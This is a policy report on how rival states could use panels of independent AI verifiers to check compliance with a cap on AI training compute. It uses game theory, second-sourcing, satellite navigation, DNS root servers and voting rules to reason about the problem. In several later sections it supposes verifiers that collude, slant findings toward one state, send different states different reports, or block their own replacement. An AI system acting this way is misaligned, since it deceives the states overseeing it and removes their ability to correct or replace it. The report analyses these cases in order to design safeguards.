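# Several Competing AI Verifiers as a Safeguard Against Dependence on One

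## What AI verifiers and brokers would do for rival states

Verification lets each state in an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Nuclear arms control has relied mostly on human inspectors, cameras and satellites for this. Since about 2024, researchers have been designing similar verification for agreements that would limit artificial intelligence, and some expect AI systems to do part of the checking.

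A *verifier* is a system or body that examines evidence and reports whether a party is keeping an agreement. The *inspected party* is the state or company whose compliance it checks. A *broker* also proposes terms, carries messages or settles disputes between the parties. If states rely on a single system for this work, it may become *indispensable*, meaning roughly that removing it would harm them more than putting up with its misconduct. The system, or whoever controls it, then has power over them. One proposed safeguard is for states to use several AI verifiers, built by different parties, that check one another and that the states can rotate and stop. The verifiers that examine the same question under one agreement form a *panel*.

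### Why rivals want to check before they accept a limit

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford report, compares states without verification to players in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. In an invented example, two states each decide whether to hold back on training more powerful AI. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state scores higher by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point each instead of 3.

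Suppose a verifier catches cheating with probability *p*, and the other state goes back to racing once it knows, leaving the cheating state with 1. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* on average, or 4 − 3*p*, against 3 for keeping the limit. Keeping the limit is the better choice when *p* is above one third, so the verifier does not have to be very good in this version.

That conclusion depends heavily on valuing a secret lead at 4. If the lead were worth 20, the verifier would have to catch cheats about nine times in ten. The same problem arises in *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks article that considers a US-China agreement under which each side must declare large training runs in advance. The agreement makes sense if neither side expects a small, temporary lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. The article concedes that a large enough lead might bring a decisive advantage,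 and a government that believed this would want to be nearly certain that cheating would be caught before it signed.

A state that holds back alone gets the 0. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that such a state may gain very little safety for the disadvantage it accepts. If an insecure AI system would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, it hardly matters which country built it. Better checking can therefore make new agreements possible. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as an example, where new ways of verifying missiles came first and widened what negotiators could realistically propose.

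### Two states, a bloc and a cap on computing power

Suppose two rival states, A and B, and a third bloc, C, agree to cap how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Each builds one verifier, and all three verifiers examine the same data centres, wherever they are. The report uses this example from here on.

Computing power is the usual choice for such a cap. United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the organisation's scientific advisers, puts first among its reasons that nobody can do without it. Harack and colleagues add that chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms. As a measure of danger, though, computation is rough. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart calls it a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,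 a group that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development.)

Verifiers would combine several kinds of evidence. According to MIRI, inspectors could count chips and install cameras, data centres could log what their chips do, and the verifying side could re-run a fraction of the logged work on hardware that everyone trusts. Large training runs also require chips to exchange a lot of data, so power draw and network traffic can help distinguish them from other work. A party trying to cheat can respond by spreading one run over many small sites.

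Suppose the cap is 4 × 10²⁵ operations and a data centre in B holds 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. No training run gets the full rate out of its chips. Over 100 days, a run at 40 per cent of that rate would use about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations and keep the agreement, while a run at 50 per cent would use about 4.3 × 10²⁵ and break it. Counting the chips cannot show which happened, so someone has to estimate the rate from power meters and similar instruments. Baker and colleagues list that estimate among the problems that still need research.

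### Reporting, judging and brokering

Under this agreement an AI system could do three different jobs, and much depends on which of them the states hand over.

*Reporting facts* means stating what the evidence contains, for example that the hall in B held 10,000 chips, that it drew a certain number of megawatts between March and June, and that eleven days of logs are missing. Another party with access to the same meters can check most of this.

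*Judging compliance* means deciding whether those facts amount to a breach. The choice between 40 and 50 per cent already involves judgement. No sensor can determine whether a training run that B stops and resumes a month later with new data is one run or two, or how much weight to give the missing eleven days, so these questions need judgement too. Harack and colleagues let the negotiating states decide how much of this to automate. States might find automatic checks sufficient, want human judgement in every verification, or want people to step in only on the rare occasions when the automatic signals are ambiguous.

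*Brokering terms* comes after the verdict. Say the panel finds a breach, B denies it, and A threatens to leave. A broker might propose that B shut one hall for six months while A keeps to the cap. Knowing what each side would settle for would help the broker find a proposal both would accept, but A and B hide this from each other. A broker that both sides confide in therefore holds information that no reporting system needs. The verification proposals described below deal with finding out what a state did, not with bargaining.

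### Reading more, and revealing less

One attraction of an AI verifier is that it could check more than human inspectors could. Harack and colleagues write that detailed rules on AI development would require "heavily automated scrutiny of computations and data". They picture human inspectors working intensively at the start to confirm what hardware is in the building. Inspectors would return later for equipment changes, random checks or a specific suspicion, and machines would monitor the site between visits.

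Much of that monitoring needs no AI. Ordinary software can compare two strings of digits or raise an alarm when a seal breaks. AI becomes more attractive when there is a lot of evidence to examine and someone may have disguised it. For example, Baker and colleagues want tests that detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run of a training job. A human expert could look for such tricks in one program, but checking everything that a large data centre runs would be much harder.

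The other attraction of an AI verifier is secrecy, which may matter more to rival states. The evidence that would prove B's innocence includes its training code, its data and the weights of its models (the numbers that make up a trained model), all of which B has good reason to keep from A. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. An AI verifier can examine the evidence inside a sealed machine and send out only a one-word verdict, whereas a human inspector would remember some of the code they read.

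Their scheme for getting that one word goes roughly as follows.

1. While B's chips work, hardware that all parties have inspected produces *cryptographic commitments*: short strings that fix what the data were without revealing them. The other parties receive the strings.
2. Later, B brings the real data to a neutral data centre that the parties built and guard together. The machines there confirm that the data match the earlier strings, so B cannot swap in a harmless substitute.
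3. Test programs run on the data. The parties have examined the machinery, but some of the test content stays secret, since an inspected party that knew every test could prepare for it.
4. Only the results leave the building.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains the principle more simply. One side runs an agreed piece of code on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can be sure that the code, data and result are genuine. The idea also has support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

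The mathematics is further along than the security of the data centres and chips. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that experts believed no civilian AI data centre could withstand serious attacks by a state with competent hackers, and MIRI warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough either. If A's intelligence service can break into the sealed machine, it can steal the secrets B put there.

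### The leading proposals and their use of AI

According to Baker and colleagues, verifiers must check that a state's declarations about its large-scale computing are true, that the computing it declares is within the rules, and that it has left nothing out. They propose six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. The proposal covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months.

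| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep traces of what they ran, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers that a rival may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data between chips and look for conflicts with declared uses | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
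| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place; trusted chips test the declarations | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a narrow, non-public route | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
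| National intelligence | Agencies use human, cyber and signals intelligence | Outsiders can hardly check the findings |

The layers that rely on people could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The technical layers could eventually do more, but they are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until research makes substantial progress. Chips, devices and people supply the evidence, and tests on the declared models, data and code return results; none of the six layers is an AI judge. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can itself concentrate information and power, and they suggest, among other remedies, requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

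In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues give a similar timetable, rating rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. They want a great deal of automation but leave open whether a human should have the last word. A footnote describes a hypothetical arrangement close to the example of A, B and C, with three devices recording network traffic. One device comes from the inspected side, one from the verifying side and one from a credible third party, and everyone is alerted automatically if the records disagree. The devices only produce strings that either match or don't, so they report data without making judgements.

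MIRI goes a little further towards an AI judge. In its summary, it suggests that AI-enabled methods could classify what a data centre's chips are doing, or evaluate a rival's model, without leaking sensitive data. An AI that classified a workload as forbidden training would already be making most of the judgement about whether a state had broken the rules. However, MIRI gives the idea only one sentence and makes it conditional on the AI having the right capabilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) have also drafted an agreement that such tools could support, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research.

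*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 24 November, is the newest of these works and has authors from both sides of the rivalry. Shih, Song and colleagues discuss how to turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims. They group the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and say these vary in maturity. Their abstract does not mention using an AI system as a judge.

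### How things stand in December 2026

The US and Chinese governments held a first dialogue on AI in September, within a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported on 26 September. The two official texts nearly match, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese side wrote "AI".

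Neither commitment imposes any limits. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. It also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to bring an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A week later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) observed that no one had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

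Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It mentions no new agreement on AI.

Unlike verification, an incident channel requires each government to take the other's word when it reports an accident with one of its own models. The United States and China, the two states that most of these proposals concern, have no treaty limiting AI yet, and so no verifier, human or artificial, to check compliance. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. A report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using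 the new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

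## What makes a verifier indispensable, and why several might not be

A verifier is indispensable if removing it would do more harm than its misconduct does. If states A, B and C remove it, they suffer whatever goes wrong while nobody is checking, and they have to pay for a replacement and accept anything it does worse. The misconduct might be false findings that favour B, for example, or the verifier's builder tripling the fee.

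Indispensability comes in degrees. The more the states would lose by removing a verifier, the more harm it can do before they would be better off without it. That limit is high if removal would be a disaster, and very low if they could replace the verifier tomorrow. Whoever controls the verifier can misuse it up to that limit without the states removing it.

### How large the allowance can get

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, states A and B each got 3 points if both kept the limit and 1 if both raced. In this example, those scores are yearly, and the agreement has ten years left and only one verifier. Building a replacement would take three years, during which both states would race.

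If the verifier's misconduct reduces each state's payoff by *m* points a year, keeping the verifier gives each state 30 − 10*m* points over the ten years. Removing it gives each state 3 points for the three years of racing and 21 for the seven years after that, or 24 in total. The states are better off keeping the verifier as long as *m* is below 0.6. They would therefore tolerate misconduct that reduced each state's payoff by half a point a year, a sixth of what the agreement brings it.

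Now suppose a second verifier has been examining the same data centres all along and can take over the day the states dismiss the first. The replacement is slightly worse, and each state loses 0.1 points a year to its missed or mistaken findings. Each state now has 29 points if they dismiss the first verifier, so neither has reason to tolerate misconduct that would lose it more than 0.1 points a year.

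| Years left in the agreement | Yearly harm the states would tolerate from a lone verifier | With a ready substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The lone verifier's allowance grows as the agreement runs down, because three years of racing would take up a larger share of the remaining time. With three years left, the states would tolerate almost anything that left the agreement better than racing, though this effect would be weaker if they expected to renew it. A standby verifier works like insurance. In the ten-year case, it is worth up to 0.5 points a year to each state if the states expect a lone verifier to use its whole allowance, and less if they expect it to behave well.

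A verifier can be the best available, or even the only one, without being indispensable. In this example, the verifier in charge was better than its substitute by only 0.1 points a year, so the states would have lost only that much by replacing it. Even a sole verifier could be dispensable if human inspectors could return to the data centres within a week and do the job nearly as well. Indispensability is also separate from trust, which is whether the states believe the verifier's reports. They may trust a verifier that they could easily replace. The dangerous case is a verifier that they no longer trust but still can't do without.

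The example also assumes that misconduct hurts both states equally, which it often wouldn't. Suppose the verifier slants its findings so that A loses 0.8 points a year and B gains 0.8. A would rather go through three years of racing than keep the verifier, while B would want to keep it. A verifier can therefore be indispensable to one state and not to another, and the outcome then depends largely on whether A can remove it without B's consent.

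### Why buyers want a second supplier

Manufacturers have a similar problem when they buy parts, and one common remedy is *second sourcing*, which means arranging for another firm to make the same part.

In an invented example, a computer maker values a chip at $100 per machine and has to spend $30 per machine designing its product around it. The chipmaker promises a price of $60, which would leave the computer maker $10 ahead. But once the computer maker has spent the $30, it would pay $95 rather than abandon the design, and the chipmaker knows it could charge that much. If the computer maker foresees this, it won't design around the chip, and the chipmaker will lose the sale.

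Farrell and Gallini (1988) modelled this situation in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* and found that a monopolist may earn more by committing in advance to let competitors in later. Customers are less afraid to adopt a product if they expect competition afterwards. The result depends on large setup costs. When these are small, the monopolist can typically earn just as much without the commitment.

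Setting up an AI verifier would be a large commitment for states. They would have to open their data centres to it and expose secrets to its machinery, and they might let their own inspection teams shrink. A government that had built by far the best verifier might therefore be wise to let its rival's verifier work alongside its own, since the rival might otherwise never agree to depend on the better one.

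The main worry with verifiers is probably quality rather than price. Shepard (1987), in *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, considers a supplier whose contracts can fix the price but not the quality. Buyers have no reason to believe its promise of good quality, because it has no competitor. If it licenses one, the two firms compete on quality and the promise becomes credible. Licensing can then be profitable even if it raises the industry's costs. Similarly, a treaty can set a verifier's fee and deadlines, but it can hardly specify how hard the verifier should look into eleven days of missing logs.

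The analogy is imperfect because a computer maker can test two chips and see which is better, whereas states would seldom learn for certain whether a data centre had broken the cap. They would therefore find it hard to tell a diligent verifier from a lazy one, and competition on quality would be weaker.

Intel and its rival AMD are the standard example of second-sourcing. The Supreme Court of California recounted in a 1994 decision that Intel needed a second producer for its 8086 microprocessor and approached AMD, which had been trying to enter the market through another chipmaker, Zilog. Intel hoped to make the 8086's design the market standard, which would secure sales of its successors. The two firms made agreements to share technology in 1976, 1982 and 1984, and later fought over what AMD was allowed to copy. According to a legal document in one of AMD's quarterly filings, AMD copied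 the microcode (the low-level instructions built into the processor) of Intel's later 486 chip "bit for bit".

A copy like that would help a customer worried about prices or a fire at Intel's factory, but not one worried about a mistake in the microcode, since both chips would contain it. AMD's right to make the copy also depended on a contract with Intel, the firm to which AMD was supposed to be the alternative. A substitute verifier that ran on the first one's code, under licence from the first one's builder, would have both weaknesses.

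A second supplier can also change how the first behaves. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* weighs the value to a buyer of being able to switch later against the existing supplier's loss of future profit. The existing supplier's early decisions depend partly on that profit, so a laboratory that expected to lose its verification contract in two years might put less work into it.

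### Satellite navigation has separate providers

Satellite navigation is a close analogy for several independent verifiers. The United States runs GPS, Russia runs GLONASS, the European Union runs Galileo and China runs BeiDou. Each system has its own satellites and ground control centres, and many receivers use more than one system.

Beutler (2019) reported in *Galileo and its Outage in July 2019 from the IGS-MGEX Perspective* that no Galileo navigation messages were available from 12 to 17 July 2019, although the satellites themselves were fine. According to DLR (2019), the German aerospace centre, the ground equipment that generates Galileo's system time and predicts its orbits malfunctioned, and the disruption affected the control centres in both Italy and Germany. Having two sites did not keep the service running. De Selding reported in *Galileo July outage caused by 'mishandling & improper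 installation of equipment'* that an independent review blamed faulty installation and the mishandling of equipment during an upgrade.

How much people lost depended on their receivers. During the outage, the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Initial Service recovery actions underway* told users that receivers using several systems would keep working with the other systems, while those using only Galileo would get no navigation message. Beutler also describes scientists who process their measurements afterwards, using more precise orbit and clock data from research centres instead of the broadcast messages. Five centres, including those in Shanghai and Wuhan, China, produced such data for Galileo, and the data showed no loss of quality.

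Galileo was indispensable, at least for that week, to anyone whose receiver used only Galileo, but not to a neighbour whose receiver also picked up GPS. The neighbour had already paid for a receiver that could use both, so switching cost nothing. The equivalent for A, B and C would be to run all three verifiers from the first day, each with its own access to the data centres. If a substitute existed only as a design, they would be closer to the three-year gap.

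Galileo's failure was also easy to notice, because the messages stopped and the service centre told users so. A verifier that had begun to favour B would keep sending reports that looked much like its earlier ones, and a ready substitute would not help until somebody noticed that the states needed it.

### Root name servers share one list

The internet's root name servers have even more backups than satellite navigation. They are part of the domain name system, which turns a name such as example.com into the numeric address that computers use. A root server stores only the locations of the servers for endings such as .com or .in. The file that lists the roughly 1,450 endings is called the *root zone*.

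Twelve organisations run the root servers. *How it Works* (2026), from a March session of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, puts the number of machines at 2,015. At another session that week, Jeff Osborn, who chairs the committee that advises on the root servers, told government delegates that 1,800 of some 1,900 machines could fail without ordinary users noticing, and that losing any one operator would not affect the rest of the network (ICANN, *GAC Meeting with the RSSAC*, 2026). Network administrators can even download the root zone and look up names without contacting a root server.

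No root server operator is indispensable by the definition used here, but all twelve serve the same file, the root zone. IANA, a part of ICANN, decides what goes into it, and a separate maintainer signs it cryptographically. An operator that altered its copy would break the signature, and computers that check signatures would reject the answer. India's delegate, Sushil Pal, objected at the same meeting that users still depend on the root zone, however many servers there are.

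Adding a second root zone would not solve this. The Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) explains that if two authorities defined the same name differently, a user's computer would accept the first answer it found. Two people who clicked the same link could reach different websites. Settling such conflicts would require a rule agreed in advance, and the two authorities would then in effect be a single authority.

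A request from Ukraine in 2022 shows the difference between the servers and the list. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off*, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke .ru and two other Russian endings and to shut down the root servers in Russia. ICANN refused, saying it had no authority to impose sanctions. Shutting down the servers would probably have achieved little, because computers in Russia could have sent their queries abroad. Removing .ru from the list, the root zone, would have changed the answer from every root server in the world. ICANN's *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine* (2022) describes the internet as a decentralised system that no single actor can control, which is a fair description of the servers but less so of the list.

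Three AI verifiers are like GPS, Galileo and the other satellite navigation systems if each has its own instruments in the data centres and its own way of interpreting the readings. If all three read one stream of logs from the same sealed machines, they are more like the internet's root servers. Whoever controls the logs then has most of the power that a lone verifier would have had. The same is true of whoever controls the AI model if all three verifiers are built on one.

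Some things still have to be the same for every verifier. The agreement can have only one cap, and A and B must use the same definition of a training run.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell how different the verifiers are. The Root Server Operators' *Root Server System 2026 Technical Diversity Report* (2026) lists three families of operating system and four name-server programs in use among the twelve organisations, but deliberately leaves out how many use each. On an ICANN mailing list, a contributor who signs as drc objected to this omission. With only such a list, outsiders couldn't rule out that every operator but one runs the same system.

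### Replacing one verifier and replacing the panel

Osborn was talking about losing one operator, and Pal about depending on the whole arrangement, so both could be right. Likewise, each verifier on a panel may be easy to replace while the panel as a whole is indispensable.

In the ten-year example, a ready substitute cut the allowance for one verifier's misconduct from 0.6 points a year to 0.1. Suppose the states come to distrust the entire panel. If a new one takes three years to build, the allowance returns to 0.6. If it takes five, because the states need several new systems and have dismissed their human inspectors, each state loses 10 points during the gap and the allowance rises to 1 point a year, which gives the panel more room for misconduct than the lone verifier had.

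The root server system, which began in 1984 with four servers, also shows how an arrangement can last without anyone planning for its replacement. At the March session, Lars-Johan Liman of the Swedish operator Netnod explained that no process exists for adding or removing an operator, and said, "I cannot quit; I am stuck here." An operator has changed at least once, when Cogent took over one of the root servers in 2002, according to Netnod's *DNS root server FAQ*, but the FAQ still calls succession an open question. A working group sent ICANN's board its proposals for a new governance structure early in 2026. Liman also saw no real reason for change because the system works well, and members of an arrangement that hardly ever fails have little reason to work out how they would leave it.

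*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. The argument relies on redundancy. An institution could keep copies of its information and its AI systems around the world, so that only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy every copy. If individual AI systems drifted from the original goal at random, the institution could put each decision to many systems with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority. It could also reset them to an earlier state, or have them check one another.

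Several of these techniques are also part of the case for plural verifiers. To address the danger of relying on a single interpreter of the institution's goals, the essay suggests having several and settling their disagreements before anyone acts on the result. For A, B and C, this would prevent one verifier from deciding alone what counts as a training run. It would also make the panel's interpretation harder to overturn.

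A verification panel would have far less power than the institution in the essay, which has uncontested military and economic dominance in the strongest version of the argument. Still, the essay suggests how states might create such an institution. Governments that disagree about values could jointly design AI systems to embody a compromise, then give those systems the means to enforce it, perhaps including military force. They would not have to decide at the start whether the arrangement should be permanent. They could make it a little more stable each decade, and there might be no single moment when it became locked in. A panel of verifiers could become indispensable in the same gradual way, as states renewed it and gave it more to do.

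The states want some durability, since an agreement that collapsed whenever one verifier broke down would be useless. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting. For a panel of verifiers, that source would be a decision by the states to replace it, and they would need some way to check compliance in the meantime. Human inspectors, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies could do some of the checking, if the states had kept them going while the AI verifiers were performing well.

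### The argument in five premises

The argument for several verifiers is that no single verifier, and nobody who controls one, could then extort concessions from the states. This argument depends on five premises.

1. *The verifiers' errors are largely independent.* If each verifier misses one breach in ten, and they miss them independently, all three will miss the same breach only once in a thousand. If they all fall for the same disguise, the figure goes back to one in ten. Agreement between them would then tell the states very little, and replacing one with another would not correct the mistake. *AGI and Lock-in* makes a similar point about computers. Independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults, but not when a meteor hits the whole machine.

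2. *The verifiers do not collude.* Verifiers that act together have the whole panel's allowance for misconduct, because the states cannot correct one by turning to another. The states may also be worse off than with a lone verifier if they take a unanimous report as proof.

3. *The others are good enough to replace any one of them.* Otherwise the substitute exists mainly on paper. In the ten-year example, a substitute that cost each state 0.6 points a year in bad findings would leave them no better off than the three-year gap did. The strongest verifier would then be indispensable even with two others beside it.

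4. *No party or verifier controls who serves.* If B chose the verifiers, it could drop any that reported against it and fill the places with systems of its own. A verifier that tested the candidates to replace it could fail them all. The panel might still have three members, but its independence would last only as long as whoever chose them allowed.

5. *States can remove or overrule a verifier and bear the result.* Without a workable procedure, A could detect misconduct, have a substitute ready and still be stuck, particularly if B was benefiting and could block the removal. Legal power may not be enough. In 2000 the Internet Architecture Board warned that it was very difficult to revoke the status of a malicious root server, because computers keep their own, often outdated, lists of servers to trust. States also have to be able to live with the outcome. If they overrule a report that B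 has broken the cap and the report was right, A faces a rival with a secret lead.

Meeting one of these premises can make another harder to meet. The simplest way to make verifiers good enough to replace one another is to build them all from the best available model, with the same training and data, but that makes shared errors more likely. Verifiers built separately by A, B and C would probably make more varied mistakes but also differ more in quality.

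Even if all five premises are true, the argument applies only to individual verifiers. Showing that the states don't depend on the panel as a whole would require a stronger version of premise 5, in which they can dismiss all the verifiers at once and manage without them until new ones are ready.

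## How several verifiers would check one another

Suppose the panel is checking B's 10,000-chip data centre. B declares that the centre's 100-day training run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the cap of 4 × 10²⁵. At their full rate, the chips could have done about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, so B is in effect claiming that they ran at 44 per cent of that rate.

### One inspection, step by step

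The states first have to decide whether the verifiers share instruments or use their own. Sharing is cheaper and exposes fewer of B's secrets, and any disagreement must then come from how the verifiers interpreted the readings. But they would have no way to notice a faulty or doctored instrument. With separate instruments they might notice it, but a disagreement could come from either the instruments or the interpretation. One compromise is for each verifier to report on its own readings before sharing them with the others.

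Different kinds of evidence also help, even with a single inspectorate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the agency compares a state's declarations with the findings of IAEA inspectors and with other information, such as news reports and trade data. For B's data centre, the equivalents might be B's declaration, the power readings and the records of the chips it bought.

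Each verifier then writes a report in an agreed format, with a figure for every item as well as a verdict. It signs the report but at first publishes only a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the report. A verifier that could read the other reports first might copy them, to save work or to avoid disagreeing with the others, and the states would have only one independent opinion. Each report also needs to include a long random number, because otherwise anyone could compute the strings for the few likely reports and see which one matched.

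At an agreed hour, all three verifiers open their reports. In practice one of them will be last, and it may withhold its own report after seeing the other two. The agreement therefore needs a rule for missing reports. For example, the states could treat an unopened report as the verdict its builder would like least. If B's verifier did not open its report on B, that would count as an alarm.

Suppose A's verifier puts the rate at 49 per cent, B's at 44 and C's at 48. Only two of those figures imply a breach. If the states compared only the verdicts, they would see a two-to-one split but not the reason for it. Comparing the reports item by item might show that all three verifiers counted the same chips and measured the same power, but that B's assumed the chips use more power for the same amount of work. The dispute is then about one number, which the verifiers can test by running a known program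 on a few hundred of B's chips and reading the meters.

If the test doesn't settle the matter, people have to take over. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out a procedure that a panel could borrow. Inspectors go through their preliminary findings with the inspected state within 24 hours of finishing, and write a final report within ten days. Inspectors who disagree may attach their own observations, and the state may add written comments. If doubts remain, the head of the organisation asks the state for clarification. If that doesn't resolve them, the case goes to the Executive Council, which consists of member states.

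Finally, the signed reports, the test results and the outcome go into a record. B would want to keep its hardware details out of any public version, but that version needs to include the verdicts and the main figures. After fifty inspections, the record might show a pattern that no single inspection could, such as B's verifier usually being four or five points below the others on B's data centres and agreeing with them everywhere else.

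### What two verifiers can tell the states

A and B might wonder why they need C's verifier. Suppose each verifier misses 10 per cent of breaches and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of clean cases, and that 100 of every 1,000 training runs they inspect break the cap. Suppose also that their errors are independent, which is a generous assumption for systems that may share models or data.

Two verifiers both raise the alarm in 81 of the 100 breaches and in only about 2 of the 900 clean cases, so a double alarm is right about 97 per cent of the time. They disagree in 18 of the breaches and about 86 of the clean cases, or roughly one inspection in ten. After a disagreement, the chance that B broke the cap is about 17 per cent, up from 10 per cent before the inspection.

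The states learn from the disagreement that one of the verifiers is wrong, but they learn little about whether B committed a breach. If they had to guess, they would blame the verifier that raised the alarm, because most runs are clean, but that is a poor reason to dismiss the verifier or its accusation. A can insist that B's verifier missed a breach, and B can insist that A's verifier invented one, because the two reports are consistent with both claims.

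A third verifier helps a lot. If it also raises the alarm, the chance of a breach rises from 17 per cent to 79 per cent, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. More evidence could serve the same purpose. The test on B's chips might be better than a third opinion, because it measures the number in dispute.

### How many alarms should count

With three verifiers, the states need a *threshold rule*, which sets how many verifiers must raise the alarm before the panel reports a breach. The results below use the same error rates.

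| Rule | Breaches missed | Clean cases with an alarm | Missed breaches per 1,000 inspections | False alarms per 1,000 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier working alone | 10% | 5% | 10 | 45 |
| Three verifiers, one alarm suffices | 0.1% | 14.3% | 0.1 | 128 |
| Three verifiers, majority | 2.8% | 0.7% | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| Three verifiers, unanimity | 27.1% | 0.01% | 27 | 0.1 |

If one alarm is enough to flag a case, the panel misses only the one breach in a thousand that all three verifiers miss. But a clean case passes only if all three clear it, which happens about 85.7 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so 14.3 per cent of clean cases trigger a false alarm. If all three must raise the alarm, false alarms become rare, but the panel catches only 72.9 per cent of breaches.

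Under majority rule, the panel misses a breach when exactly two verifiers miss it (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7 per cent) or when all three do (0.1 per cent). It misses fewer breaches than a lone verifier and raises fewer false alarms. Each of the other rules improves on a lone verifier in one of these respects and is worse in the other. When one alarm suffices, more than half of all alarms would accuse a state that had kept the agreement. When all three verifiers must agree, the panel almost never accuses a state wrongly, but it misses more than a quarter of breaches.

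Whether that is too many depends on how much a state gains by cheating. In the earlier example, the states had to catch about nine in ten cheats when a secret lead was worth 20 points. Unanimity would catch far fewer than that, though it would be enough if the lead were worth only 4 points.

The states could let a single alarm trigger a closer look but require a majority for a formal finding. They would then have about 228 closer looks per 1,000 inspections, most of them at clean sites. But they would also have another chance to confirm breaches that only one verifier had spotted, before accusing anyone.

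These figures also depend on every verifier trying to get the answer right. Suppose B's verifier always clears B. If one alarm suffices, the panel still misses 1 per cent of B's breaches, because either of the other two verifiers can raise the alarm. With majority rule it misses 19 per cent, and with unanimity it misses all of them. Now suppose B's verifier is honest but A's always accuses B. If one alarm suffices, the panel finds against B at every inspection. With majority rule, B faces a false finding in nearly 10 per cent of clean cases, and with unanimity in 0.25 per cent.

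Majority rule is the only one of these rules under which no verifier can force or block a finding by itself. But one biased verifier would still reduce the share of B's breaches that the panel catches from 97 per cent to 81 per cent, which is too low when a secret lead is worth 20 points.

### When a verifier gives different states different reports

A dishonest verifier can also tell A that B broke the cap while telling B that B complied, so that the states count different votes.

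Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the others, and some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. The loyal generals need a method that ensures that they all follow the same order, and that it is the commander's order if the commander is loyal.

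No method works with three generals and one traitor. On the panel, suppose C's verifier reports "breach" to A's verifier, but B's verifier tells A's that C's reported "no breach". Either C's verifier sent two different reports, or B's is lying about the one it received. A's verifier receives the same two messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which of the others is dishonest.

Adding a fourth participant, D, solves this. C's verifier sends its report to the other three, each of them passes what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three versions. If C's verifier honestly reports "breach" and B's lies about the report, A's verifier receives "breach" from C's and D's and "no breach" from B's, so it correctly settles on "breach". If C's verifier lies, the other three are honest and end up with the same three versions, so they reach the same answer whatever C's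 verifier sent.

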